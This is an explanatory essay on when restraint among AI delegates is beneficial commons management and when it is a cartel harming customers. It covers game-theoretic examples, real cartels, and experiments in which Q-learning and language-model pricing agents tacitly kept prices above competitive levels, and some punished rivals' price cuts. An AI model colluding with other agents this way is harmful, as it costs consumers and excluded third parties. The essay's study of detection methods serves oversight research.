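# When cooperation among AI delegates becomes collusion against third parties

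## How can the same restraint be good among fishers and bad among sellers?

An AI delegate is a software agent that acts for a person or firm, its principal, in dealings with others. It might set prices for an online shop, bid for advertising space, or decide how much data a company sends through a network it shares with other companies. Delegates of different principals often meet in situations where each could take a little more for its own side, but every principal would do worse if all of them did. Each may then hold back on condition that the others do too. People have long done the same, and economists call it conditional cooperation.

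The standard argument for restraint comes from the commons, a shared resource that becomes less productive for others when anyone uses it. The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the best-known illustration in 1968, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Network Models* (2018) retells it. Herdsmen share a pasture. Whoever adds a cow gets the whole benefit, but they all lose grazing, so they add too many cows. Fishers on a lake and companies whose data travels over one congested link have the same incentive to overuse what they share. When the users of a commons manage to take less, most people approve.

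Few people think well of a cartel, a group of sellers who jointly limit output or keep prices up. In *Prisoners' Dilemma*, Dixit and Nalebuff give the example of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, in which Saudi Arabia restrains its production even though it knows that smaller members will cheat. Collusion is the general word for cooperation at somebody else's expense among parties whom others expect to compete. It is explicit if the parties communicate and tacit if they don't. Buyers can also collude, as when the members of a bidding ring agree not to bid against one another at an auction.

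The behaviour looks much the same in both settings. *Reciprocal Altruism as a Felony*, an essay on antitrust (the American name for competition law), describes cartel price fixing as reciprocity, meaning that a firm does something that will profit it only if competing firms do something similar. The same description fits fishers who limit their catch. Macmillan's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*, a textbook chapter, says that cooperation is hard to keep up both when it is good, as in preventing overfishing, and when it is bad, as in maintaining a cartel. A fishery and a cartel can even be exactly the same game.

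### Two players and the number 12

Let two players each choose a quantity, x1 and x2. Each earns their own quantity times whatever the two of them leave of 12:

- player 1 earns x1(12 − x1 − x2)
- player 2 earns x2(12 − x1 − x2)

Suppose first that they are fishers, and that x1 and x2 are the days each spends on the lake. Each day of fishing yields 12 − x1 − x2 boxes of fish, so the yield per day falls as their total days rise. They sell at a world price of 1 per box, which they cannot affect, and their time costs them nothing.

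Now suppose that they are the only two sellers of some good. Each seller's x is the number of units it puts on the market, and production costs nothing. If the two offer Q units in total, buyers will take them all at a price of P = 12 − Q. Each seller earns its quantity times the price, which is again x(12 − x1 − x2).

If player 1 takes x2 as given, the best reply is (12 − x2)/2, and player 2 reasons likewise. Both players give their best reply only when each chooses 4, and each then earns 4 × 4 = 16. These choices are the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of actions in which no player gains by changing only their own. If both players chose the same x, each would earn x(12 − 2x), which is largest at x = 3, where each earns 3 × 6 = 18.

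The difficulty is that 3 does not hold by itself. Against a partner who chooses 3, a player who goes back to 4 earns 4 × 5 = 20 and leaves the partner with 15. (A choice of 4.5 would do slightly better still, at 20.25, but whole numbers make the point.) With only the two actions available, the payoffs are these, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 chooses 3 | Player 2 chooses 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses 3** | 18, 18 | 15, 20 |
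| **Player 1 chooses 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by choosing 4 than 3, whatever the other does (20 against 18, or 16 against 15), but both earn less if they both choose 4 than if they both choose 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the puzzle is commonly seen as a conflict between individual and group rationality. Selfish players who meet only once will not sustain the restraint, but those who meet repeatedly may, because each can respond to the other's cheating in later rounds. This is true of both the fishers and the sellers.

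The two stories match whatever numbers are used. *Joint Production Games and Share Functions* (Cornes and Hartley, 2000) puts open-access resources and Cournot oligopoly (the textbook model of a few sellers who each choose a quantity) into a single class of games, in which a player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and the sum of everyone's actions. *A Free Lunch in the Commons* (Kotchen and Salant, 2009) writes both as one formula. In its commons, a user who supplies a tenth of the total effort gets a tenth of the total catch, so each user earns effort times the average catch per unit of effort, minus costs. If one unit of effort makes one unit of output and the price falls as output grows, the formula becomes the Cournot model. So any such commons with a fixed price has a matching oligopoly, whose demand curve is the curve that relates total effort to revenue per unit of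 effort in the commons. The players' payoffs are the same in both games for every combination of choices.

### The people who are not in the table

The table above includes only two players. An excluded party is anyone who is affected by a joint restraint but has no say in it. To judge how excluded parties fare, we need a competitive benchmark, which is the outcome without the joint restraint. Below, the benchmark is Nash play, 4 each.

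The fishers' customers lose nothing, because they pay the world price whether or not the fishers hold back. Restraint also increases the catch. Eight days on the lake at 4 boxes a day bring in 32 boxes, while six days at 6 boxes a day bring in 36, because at eight days the two fishers are already past the point where the total catch is largest.

The sellers' restraint harms their customers. The quantity sold drops from 8 to 6 and the price rises from 4 to 6. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they pay. With a straight demand curve, it is the area of the triangle between the curve and the price, which falls from ½ × 8 × 8 = 32 to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. So customers lose 14, while the two sellers together gain 4. Total surplus, which adds the sellers' profits to consumer surplus, falls from 64 to 54. The lost 10 is what the two units no longer sold were worth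 to the buyers who would have bought them.

Kotchen and Salant find the same difference in how outsiders fare, but they study taxes and regulations that raise everyone's costs, not players who hold back by choice as in the example here. In the oligopoly, the higher cost makes firms produce less, which raises the price and hurts consumers. In the commons with a fixed price, it makes users exert less effort and doesn't affect consumers. Kotchen and Salant still describe the cost increase in the commons as a "collusive mechanism" that also relieves congestion.

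In a third reading, outsiders benefit from the restraint. The two players send data over a link with a capacity of 12, and the value to them of each unit they send equals the capacity they leave free. Other people's low-priority traffic uses that free capacity and never slows the two senders down. When the senders cut back from 4 units each to 3, the free capacity rises from 4 to 6.

| | Both choose 4 | Both choose 3 |
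|---|---|---|
| Each player's payoff, in all three readings | 16 | 18 |
| Fishers: price that fish buyers pay | 1 | 1 |
| Sellers: consumer surplus | 32 | 18 |
| Sellers: total surplus | 64 | 54 |
| Senders: spare capacity for other traffic | 4 | 6 |

The difference between the two cases grows with the number of players. With eleven players, each plays 1 at the Nash equilibrium, for a total of 11, and earns 1. If they are sellers, the price is 1 and consumer surplus is 60.5, nearly double what it was with two sellers. If they are fishers, they catch 11 boxes in total from a lake that could yield 36. As the number of players grows without limit, the total approaches 12. The sellers' price then falls to zero, equal to their cost, and total surplus reaches its maximum of 72, all of which goes to customers. The lake, however, yields no fish. Competition therefore helps the sellers' customers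 but ruins the fishery, even though sellers and fishers earn identical payoffs throughout.

A delegate might decide whether to join in a restraint using a rule whose only input is the participants' payoffs. The rule could be "hold back if all of us gain", "maximise our joint profit", or something much subtler that came out of training and that nobody wrote down. The fishery and the cartel give the rule the same input, so the delegate will hold back in both or in neither. If fishers should hold back and sellers should not, the rule is wrong in one of the two cases. A cleverer rule with the same input would not help, because the participants' payoffs don't distinguish the cases.

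Real delegates have more to go on than a table of payoffs. An agent that sets the price of printer ink has plenty of evidence that it is among sellers in a market rather than fishers on a lake, and its rule can use that evidence. But such a rule uses more than the participants' payoffs, and someone still has to decide which other facts it should use and how much weight to give them. The gains and losses of excluded parties are the obvious candidates, because a gain of 4 for the participants looks quite different when outsiders lose 14 than when they lose nothing.

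### What would each player want both to do?

One family of rules seems at first to offer a way out, because it sounds so much like ethics. A universalization rule tells a decision maker to choose the action that he or she would want everyone in a stated group to take. The economist John Roemer has given the idea a precise form. In Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, each player asks: "what action would I most like all of us to take?" The formal definition covers games in which all players choose from the same set of strategies. A strategy E* is a simple Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i and every available strategy E,

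V_i(E*, …, E*) ≥ V_i(E, …, E),

where V_i is player i's payoff. In words, no player would prefer any other strategy, given that all must play the same one. The name comes from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, to act only in ways that one could want to become universal.

A Kantian player considers changing everyone's action at once, whereas a Nash player considers changing only their own and holds the others fixed. In a symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, Kantian players all maximise the same function, so they agree on the best choice.

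For the two players above, that function is x(12 − 2x). Its slope, 12 − 4x, is zero at x = 3, so the simple Kantian equilibrium is 3 for fishers, sellers and senders alike. The two-action table gives the same result, since each player gets 18 when both hold back and 16 when neither does. Roemer shows that Kantian players who may randomise cooperate only part of the time in some prisoner's dilemmas, namely those where a lone cheat gains more than the partner loses. Here the cheat gains 2 and the partner loses 3, so both always hold back.

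Roemer proves that when all the fishers on a lake are alike, their Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient, which means that no change could make one of them better off without making another worse off. He proves this once for the outcomes that the game allows and once for the whole fishing economy, because the fishers could divide their catch in ways that the game rules out. But everyone in that economy fishes. If two sellers replace the fishers, the first result still holds, because their joint profit can't exceed 36 and so neither can earn more than 18 unless the other earns less. The second result fails once the economy includes the customers. They could pay the two sellers 40 to produce 12 units and keep a surplus of 32 instead of 18, which would make both the sellers and the customers better off.

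The rule also doesn't depend on kindness, which might otherwise have kept a Kantian out of a cartel. Roemer insists that cooperation is separate from altruism. Two people can build a house together to live in without caring about each other. His cooperators do need solidarity, in the sense of sharing the same situation, and trust that the others will reason as they do. He thinks that few people apply the rule regardless of what others do, and that many are "conditional Kantian optimizers", who apply it when they expect enough others to. Two sellers with the same costs and customers also share the same situation, so a delegate that followed Roemer's rule would be a dependable member of a cartel as well as a considerate fisher.

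In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit treats many social norms as solutions to prisoner's dilemmas. According to Sunstein's review, *Where Do Norms Come From?*, she argues that people in such a dilemma cannot easily reach the outcome that suits them all without a norm and some sanction behind it. The review's examples include paying income tax, keeping a promise and not cutting across a neighbour's lawn. Ullmann-Margalit also takes the familiar reproach "what if everyone did that?", which closely resembles Roemer's question, as a sign of how strong a psychological hold these norms have.

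On pages 44 and 45, Ullmann-Margalit argues that it sometimes makes sense for norms or the law to keep people in a prisoner's dilemma, even though all of the above suggests that getting them out is good. Her example is antitrust. Sunstein considers this exception important and underappreciated. The story that gave the game its name is another example. The prosecutor who questions the two suspects separately wants both to confess, and if they are guilty, the public has reason to want that too.

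With the numbers used here, a law against coordination keeps the two sellers at 16 each instead of 18 to spare their customers a loss of 14. The same law would leave the two fishers with 4 less between them, and no buyer of fish would be better off.

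## Do the conditions that protect a commons also protect a cartel?

In the two-player example, a player who goes back to 4 while the partner stays at 3 earns 20 instead of 18. If the two meet repeatedly, each can try to deter this by choosing 3 as long as both have always chosen 3, and choosing 4 for ever once either has not. Economists call this rule a grim trigger.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the players care about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now. Impatient players have a low δ, and so do players who may never meet again, because a round that might not happen is worth less.

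A cheat gains 20 − 18 = 2, once. From the next round on, both players choose 4 and earn 16 instead of 18, so the cheat loses 2 in every later round. Today's value of those losses is 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least 2, and that gives

δ ≥ (20 − 18)/(20 − 16) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the gain from cheating, and the bottom is how far the cheat's payoff drops when the punishment starts. The threat is credible because 4 is each player's best reply to 4, so neither would want to stop the punishment alone. Fishers and sellers need the same patience, and the threshold for both rises to about 0.53 if the cheat plays 4.5 instead of 4.

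Restraint is also harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to notice or when there are more players. If it takes two rounds to notice the cheating, the cheat collects the extra 2 twice, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. With eleven players and a cheat who deviates in the most profitable way, δ must be at least 0.77, even though holding back would raise each player's payoff from 1 to about 3.27. In *What Determines Cartel Success?*, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) give the general reason why more players make this harder: as firms are added, each one's share of the joint profit shrinks, but a firm that undercuts the rest can still take the whole market for a while.

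Impatience is unlikely to prevent restraint among software delegates. A delegate that resets prices every hour loses almost nothing by waiting one more round, so its δ is close to 1. But patience only makes restraint possible; it doesn't guarantee it. Two players who always choose 4 are also in equilibrium, and so are many pairs who hold back a little less than they could. Levenstein and Suslow list three problems that any cartel has to solve: its members must settle on a common plan, keep one another from cheating, and keep outsiders from entering or expanding. People who share a commons face much the same problems.

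### An irrigation system and a citric acid cartel

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how users of a commons manage it without an outside authority. She and her colleagues coded case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers and 47 irrigation systems. The specific rules of successful groups varied too much from place to place, so she identified broader regularities, which she called design principles. In lasting systems, users know who may use the resource and where it ends. They monitor one another, punish a first offence lightly and repeated offences more heavily, and have a cheap local way to settle disputes. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than 100 studies that assessed the principles, and about two thirds supported them.

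Economists' list of conditions for cartels sounds similar: few members, barriers to entry, prices or sales that members can see, and punishments that members expect one another to carry out. An example of each kind of group shows how close the two lists are. Farmers around the Spanish city of Valencia have run their irrigation canals under their own written rules since the fifteenth century. Producers of citric acid, a food additive, fixed prices in the early to mid-1990s. The European Commission (2006) welcomed a judgment that upheld its fines on two members of that cartel, Jungbunzlauer and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM).

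**Boundaries and barriers to entry.** In Valencia the right to water belongs to particular plots of land, so everyone on a canal knows who may draw from it. The citric acid cartel also knew its members. The five of them made 60% of the world's output when they formed the cartel, according to *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010). But knowing who belongs to a cartel doesn't stop anyone else from making citric acid. To keep others out, a cartel needs a barrier, such as a costly plant or a technology that others lack, and Chinese producers outside the cartel had already overcome it.

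**Monitoring and visible sales.** Valencia's farmers take water in a fixed order. The next farmer waits at the ditch and has good reason to notice if the one before takes too long, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort. Sellers in a cartel find monitoring harder because they can't see a rival's secret discounts. The citric acid producers dealt with this by reporting their monthly tonnage for each region to the office of their trade association's president by the seventh of the following month. The office then telephoned each firm's figures to all the producers.

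**Graduated sanctions and credible punishment.** Commons users and cartels both usually punish cheating less harshly than a grim trigger, which ends cooperation for good after one offence. Ostrom and her colleagues found no case in which users of a commons punished a cheat that way. A Valencian farmer who takes water out of turn pays a fine. In the citric acid cartel, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from firms that had sold less. Levenstein and Suslow find that cartels generally much prefer investing in monitoring to fighting price wars. Milder penalties make sense if members can make mistakes. A firm's sales may fall because a rival cheated or because customers bought less, and under a grim trigger one wrong guess would end cooperation permanently. The threshold of 0.5 therefore shows when the harshest threat could keep two players cooperating, but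 not how lasting groups usually behave. The possibility of a price war may still be what makes cartel members accept the milder penalty.

**Settling disputes.** In Valencia, canal users elect farmers to a water court, which hears complaints orally, without lawyers, and decides on the spot. The citric acid cartel had to improvise. By the end of 1991 one member, Haarmann & Reimer, was obliged to buy 7,000 tons from ADM and was reluctant to pay. The Hoffmann-La Roche executive who chaired the cartel's meetings told the firm that refusing would undermine the trust the cartel depended on, and it eventually bought the citric acid. Such quarrels matter more than the theory suggests, since most of it is about cheating. In the studies that Levenstein and Suslow survey, the most frequent causes of cartel failure are entry by outsiders and bargaining problems.

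A commons and a cartel rely on largely the same internal mechanisms. A platform that helps delegates share a congested network by showing each what the others do and letting them penalise small breaches would also give sellers' delegates much of what they need to form a cartel.

The evidence on cartels is weaker than these parallels may suggest, because researchers mostly know about cartels that were exposed. From this limited evidence, Levenstein and Suslow estimate that cartels last about five years on average, though many break up within a year and some last for decades. Several irrigation systems and alpine pastures have lasted for centuries, so cartels may lack something that these commons have.

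### Outsiders and secrecy

One condition to compare is control over outsiders. Bos and Harrington model a market in which firms differ in capacity and only some of them collude. The outsiders price just below the cartel and sell everything they can make, while the members leave some capacity idle to keep the price up. A small firm does best to stay out, because joining would hardly change the price but would require it to cut its own sales. A large firm has more to gain from joining because its capacity affects the price. When firms are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel made up of the largest ones.

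This means a cartel can survive alongside outsiders as long as they stay small. But the model holds every firm's capacity fixed, while real outsiders can build new plants. Bos and Harrington report that in the vitamin B1 cartel, which also left out Chinese suppliers, the members' share of the world market fell from 70% to 52% in three years as Chinese supply grew. Chinese supply also weakened the citric acid cartel. Imports from China rose sharply from mid-1993, the members accused one another of cheating, and selective price cuts meant to win back customers failed to stabilise the cartel.

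A commons has the same weakness, since restraint raises the catch per day and makes the lake more attractive to newcomers. Suppose the two players hold back at 3 each and a third arrives who hasn't agreed to any limit. The newcomer's best reply is (12 − 6)/2 = 3. The total is now 9, which leaves 3 of the 12, and each player earns 3 × 3 = 9. Three players each pursuing only their own gain would also choose 3 and earn 9, so the newcomer's arrival has eliminated the whole gain from holding back.

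For the original pair it makes no difference whether they are fishers or sellers. It makes a great difference to everyone else:

| | Two hold back at 3 | A third player joins at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of each original player | 18 | 9 |
| Fishers: total catch | 36 | 27 |
| Sellers: price | 6 | 3 |
| Sellers: consumer surplus | 18 | 40.5 |

When the third fisher adds three days of work, the lake yields 9 fewer boxes, whereas the third seller more than undoes the cartel's harm to customers. Keeping others out can therefore help conserve a fishery, but it adds to the harm a cartel does. For example, a cartel of district heating pipe makers organised a boycott of the customers and suppliers of Powerpipe, a Swedish firm that had declined to join. Boundaries around a commons also harm the people they exclude, though. A farmer near Valencia whose land has no water right cannot draw from the canal,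 however efficient the system is for those inside it.

The other difference is secrecy. Valencia's water court meets on Thursdays in front of the cathedral, where anyone can listen. The citric acid producers typically held their secret meetings on the evening before their trade association's official assembly, which gave them a reason to be in the same town. A public rule is easier to learn, check and enforce. One of Ostrom's principles is that the government should recognise the users' right to make their own rules. Members of a price-fixing cartel cannot ask a court to enforce their quotas, and their own sales staff, their customers or a disgruntled member may report them.

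This difference comes from the law, since cartels can work openly where they are legal. Levenstein and Suslow find that successful cartels in industries with many firms almost always rely on an industry association. Where such associations are legally restricted and monitored, cartels do better in industries with few firms. The law can thus deny cartels some of the formal organization that a commons is free to use, but two or three firms may not need much of it.

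Another of Ostrom's principles is that most people affected by the rules should have a part in changing them. If "affected" means only the users, a cartel can satisfy this as well as a fishery can, but the cartel fails if the word also includes customers.

### Restraint without threats

These conditions all support reciprocity, in which each party holds back because the others would otherwise retaliate. Roemer's Kantian players, who choose the action they would like everyone to take, don't need them. They choose 3 even if they will meet only once, when δ is zero and threats of future retaliation have no effect. The number of players doesn't matter in the same way either. Eleven Kantian sellers would each supply 6/11 and keep the price at 6, as long as each trusted the others to reason as it does.

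Roemer thinks this happens in practice, and one of his examples looks a good deal like collusion. About 40 fruit pickers on a British farm shared a fixed daily wage bill in proportion to how much each had picked, so picking faster took money from the others. The pickers slowed down, and those who had been under the scheme longer slowed down more. Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, the economists who ran the experiment, thought either altruism or a tacit agreement backed by threats might explain the slowdown. Roemer objects that they give no evidence of altruism, punishment or ostracism, and finds it more likely that the pickers had learned to think as Kantians.

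Roemer's reading is possible, but a lack of reported threats is weak evidence that there were none. In another paper on fruit pickers paid in this way, Bandiera and colleagues found that the pickers held back only where they could see one another work. This would make sense if they feared a response from the others, or if they cooperated only when they could check that others did. It is hard to explain if they were Kantians, who would hold back regardless. Roemer also allows that people who follow such a norm may punish those who break it, so real groups could easily combine the norm with punishment.

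The difference matters for detecting collusion. Reciprocal sellers must be ready to respond to cheating, and an investigator can look for that response, though past prices may not show it. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research on OPEC, explains that in the standard models the punishment is so severe that nobody ever cheats, so the punishment is never used. Levenstein and Suslow warn that when a price war does break out, it is hard to tell whether the cartel is punishing someone or falling apart. With software, an investigator who has access to the delegate can test its response to cheating by pairing it with a scripted partner that holds back for a while and then stops. Ordinary competitors also react to rivals, so a reaction alone proves little. The delegate's behavior is suspicious if it passes up the 20 while its partner holds back and stops passing it up once the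 partner cheats.

A Kantian that holds back whatever others do would pass this test. It would stay at 3, accept 15, and look harmless, although two such delegates would keep the price at 6. A conditional Kantian, which stops holding back when it no longer expects others to cooperate, would look much like a reciprocal player. One way to tell them apart is to observe a single meeting that both sides know is their last. A purely self-interested reciprocal seller then has no reason to hold back, while a Kantian that trusts its partner still has one.

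Even holding back in a last meeting would not identify the motive, because a delegate that maximises the sellers' joint profit would do the same. Roemer proves that for two players whose payoff is income minus a cost of effort, Kantian reasoning and maximising the sum of both payoffs lead to the same outcomes. When there is no threat to find, an investigator has to compare the actual price with the price under Nash play, 6 against 4 in the example. In a real market, that requires estimating costs and demand.

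## Do AI pricing and bidding agents collude?

In a simulated market, researchers set costs and demand instead of having to estimate them, so they can calculate what sellers would charge at the Nash equilibrium of a single round and what they would charge if they acted as one monopolist. Most experiments on AI pricing agents compare the agents' final prices with these two benchmarks.

One common measure is the collusion index:

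Δ = (average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit)

The index is 0 if sellers earn the Nash profit and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit. In the two-seller example, where these profits are 16 and 18, sellers who earned 17 each would score 0.5. Despite its name, it measures only profit, and sellers can earn high profits without colluding.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, takes both the index and the simulated market from Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Sellers in this market choose prices rather than quantities (Bertrand competition). Their products differ slightly, so a seller who undercuts the others wins many of their customers but not all. Calvano and colleagues' agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is given last round's prices, and tries random prices less and less often. Pairs of these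 agents learned to charge more than the Nash price without communicating. They also learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then return to the high price.

Fish and colleagues put language models into the same market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each seller's delegate was GPT-4, prompted to maximise long-run profit and given a record of recent rounds and its own earlier notes. The delegates could communicate only through their prices. They soon charged more than the Nash price, and seemingly innocuous changes to the prompt affected how much more.

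### When sellers run different software

In both experiments, all the sellers ran the same software, but real sellers buy different tools. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether prices stay high when sellers use different tools. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. With two sellers, the Nash price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.92. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time.

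More patient agents charged higher prices, much as the theory of repeated games predicts. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 in their prompts settled at $1.80 on average, 22% above the Nash price. Two agents with a discount factor of zero settled at $1.47, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at $1.62. Two patient agents also charged less, about $1.58, when only one of them could see the other's past prices. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed seller used that information to undercut the other.

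Pairing a language model with a Q-learner lowered prices more. They ended 2% above Nash if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning, and none of the 20 runs stabilized. A difference in model size hardly affected the price. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one reached $1.78, though they needed 458 rounds instead of 195.

Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. This is less clear than it looks because they compare every price with $1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. In this type of market, a seller's Nash price is its cost plus μ/(1 − s), where s is its share of all potential customers and μ measures how different the products are. Adding sellers reduces each one's share, which lowers the Nash price. The table assumes that only the number of sellers changed, and it uses the settings of Calvano and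 colleagues (μ = 0.25 and a cost of 1), which reproduce the two-seller benchmarks.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price the agents reached | Above the two-seller Nash price | Above the Nash price for that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

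Three agents charged the full monopoly price. With five, prices never settled, and the lowest price in the last round averaged 1.51, about 15% more than five competing sellers would charge. Adding sellers seems to weaken the agents' restraint on price competition, but five sellers were not enough to remove it.

Lee tested sellers that use models from different companies, as real sellers are very likely to. Four sellers shared the market, each running on the cheapest model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Sellers had an incentive to undercut each other. A seller that drops from the monopoly price of 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep theirs unchanged raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured the last 50 rounds.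 In the table below, consumer surplus is 1 at the Nash price and 0 at the monopoly price.

| Who sells | Collusion index Δ | Average price | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 |
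| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 |

Judging by profit can make overpricing look like fierce competition. The four GPT sellers had a negative Δ even though their average price was well above the monopoly price. They charged so much that customers stopped buying, which hurt the sellers as well. Something similar happened in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, where all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. They earned less than half the Nash profit, but in their notes they described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

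Mixing models made no significant difference on average, and the direction of the difference depended on which models took part. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them, so a market with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at a higher price. These patterns are only suggestive, because none of the seven mixtures differs significantly from its unmixed counterparts on Lee's main test after correction for running seven tests. The market with one model of each kind comes closest, and its difference is significant on a second test.

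The sellers that kept prices high also earned less than those that followed. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That gap was enough for DeepSeek's sellers to score 0.87 on the index and Gemini's only 0.59. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. Sellers that tolerate this much undercutting are not much like the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied.

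Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up a market. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two agents, running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, chose how much of each of two goods their firms would produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without communicating, each firm withdrew from the good in which its rival had the advantage. This saves resources because the cheaper producer makes each good, but it leaves buyers of each good with a single seller. In a 2026 follow-up that Lee also describes, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran newer models in this kind of market and found that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

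### The same model can price high or low

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices depend heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. The paper uses a more competitive market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale, so the Nash price is close to cost.

In one setup, the agent saw the full record of recent prices, including its rival's, and chose a price every round. Pairs of these agents kept prices so high that consumers got only 15% of the total surplus. In the other setup, the agent saw a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices. Every 25 or 50 rounds, it set the probabilities that a program used to draw its prices. With pairs of these agents, consumers got 95% of the surplus.

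To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to a market with differentiated goods and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each variant. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent had to issue probabilities instead of a price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the full record with a summary. These results fit what Keppo and colleagues found about unequal access to data, as well as the older literature on cartels, whose members need to see one another's prices or sales.

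Hiding prices from an agent doesn't always keep prices low. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that could see everything with one that couldn't see its rival's price. The agent that could see everything kept returning to high prices. The other agent kept making sales as it raised its own price, so it followed its rival upward and took 71% of the profit. The market price averaged 0.26 over the last 100 rounds, compared with a ceiling of 0.36 and a competitive price of about 0.13 or less. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this "collusion" because of the word's legal meaning.

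### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high prices cannot show whether agents collude. In their view, a cartel holds only if a member that cheats can expect punishment, and past prices may not show whether cheating would be punished.

To see how a rival responds when an agent cheats, researchers pause a running market and copy it, along with the agents' histories, their notes and the random numbers that will affect their next choices. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for a single round, typically by 10%, and then let both versions continue. Because the two versions differ only in the cut, any later difference in the rival's price is due to the cut. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63, a rival that moves to 1.63 in the next round has matched the cut in full,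 which counts as a response of 1.

Sellers that aren't colluding also lower their prices when a rival does. In this market, a seller that maximizes only its profit in the current round lowers its price by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is clearly larger than that and the cut was unprofitable for the seller who made it.

They add some checks for agents that follow a habit. In some runs, an agent has no rival or is told to care only about the current round, so it has nobody to collude with or no reason to. In others, they multiply all amounts of money by ten. This changes nothing important about the game, so an agent that responds to the game itself should end up at the same point between the Nash and monopoly prices. Finally, they confirm that the test catches agents prompted to punish.

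Q-learners in the pricing game punished price cuts by responding with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money by doing so. This supports the result of Calvano and colleagues.

Tran and Yu tested nine language models as pricing agents using only a prompt, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full (a ratio of 1.01), whereas a seller maximising its current profit would have matched 37% of the cut. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. Other models set high prices but showed no sign of punishing price cuts. Changing the currency shifted the price index in six of seven configurations of open-weight models (six models, one tested both with and without reasoning). Those agents seem to have anchored on the numbers in the prompt.

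Tran and Yu also question earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues had found that a seller's price tends to follow its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu got the same pattern from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, when they instructed it to care only about the current round, which removes any reason to punish. They did not retest GPT-4, so the agents of 2024 may still have been punishing, but this pattern can't prove it. What agents write is also weak evidence, because several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation without ever retaliating.

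### Two pairs with the same prices

Tran and Yu provide the clearest demonstration. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the profit that followed its choices. They trained it against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

Agents that trained against copies of themselves learned to price about half a unit above their cost, whatever the rival did. This put their prices close to the Nash price.

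Other agents trained against a tit-for-tat rival, which copies the agent's last price. They learned that undercutting was unprofitable and kept their prices high. When two copies of the same agent competed, both charged twice their cost and earned 1.5 times the Nash profit. But they hadn't learned to punish undercutting themselves. Neither reacted when the other cut its price by 10%, so the cut was profitable.

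A third group of agents trained against a rival that often undercut them, and they learned to match its cuts. Two copies of such an agent also charged twice their cost and earned almost exactly the same profit as the previous pair. But when one was forced to cut its price by 10%, the other responded fully and the cut lost money. Only this forced cut distinguishes the two pairs.

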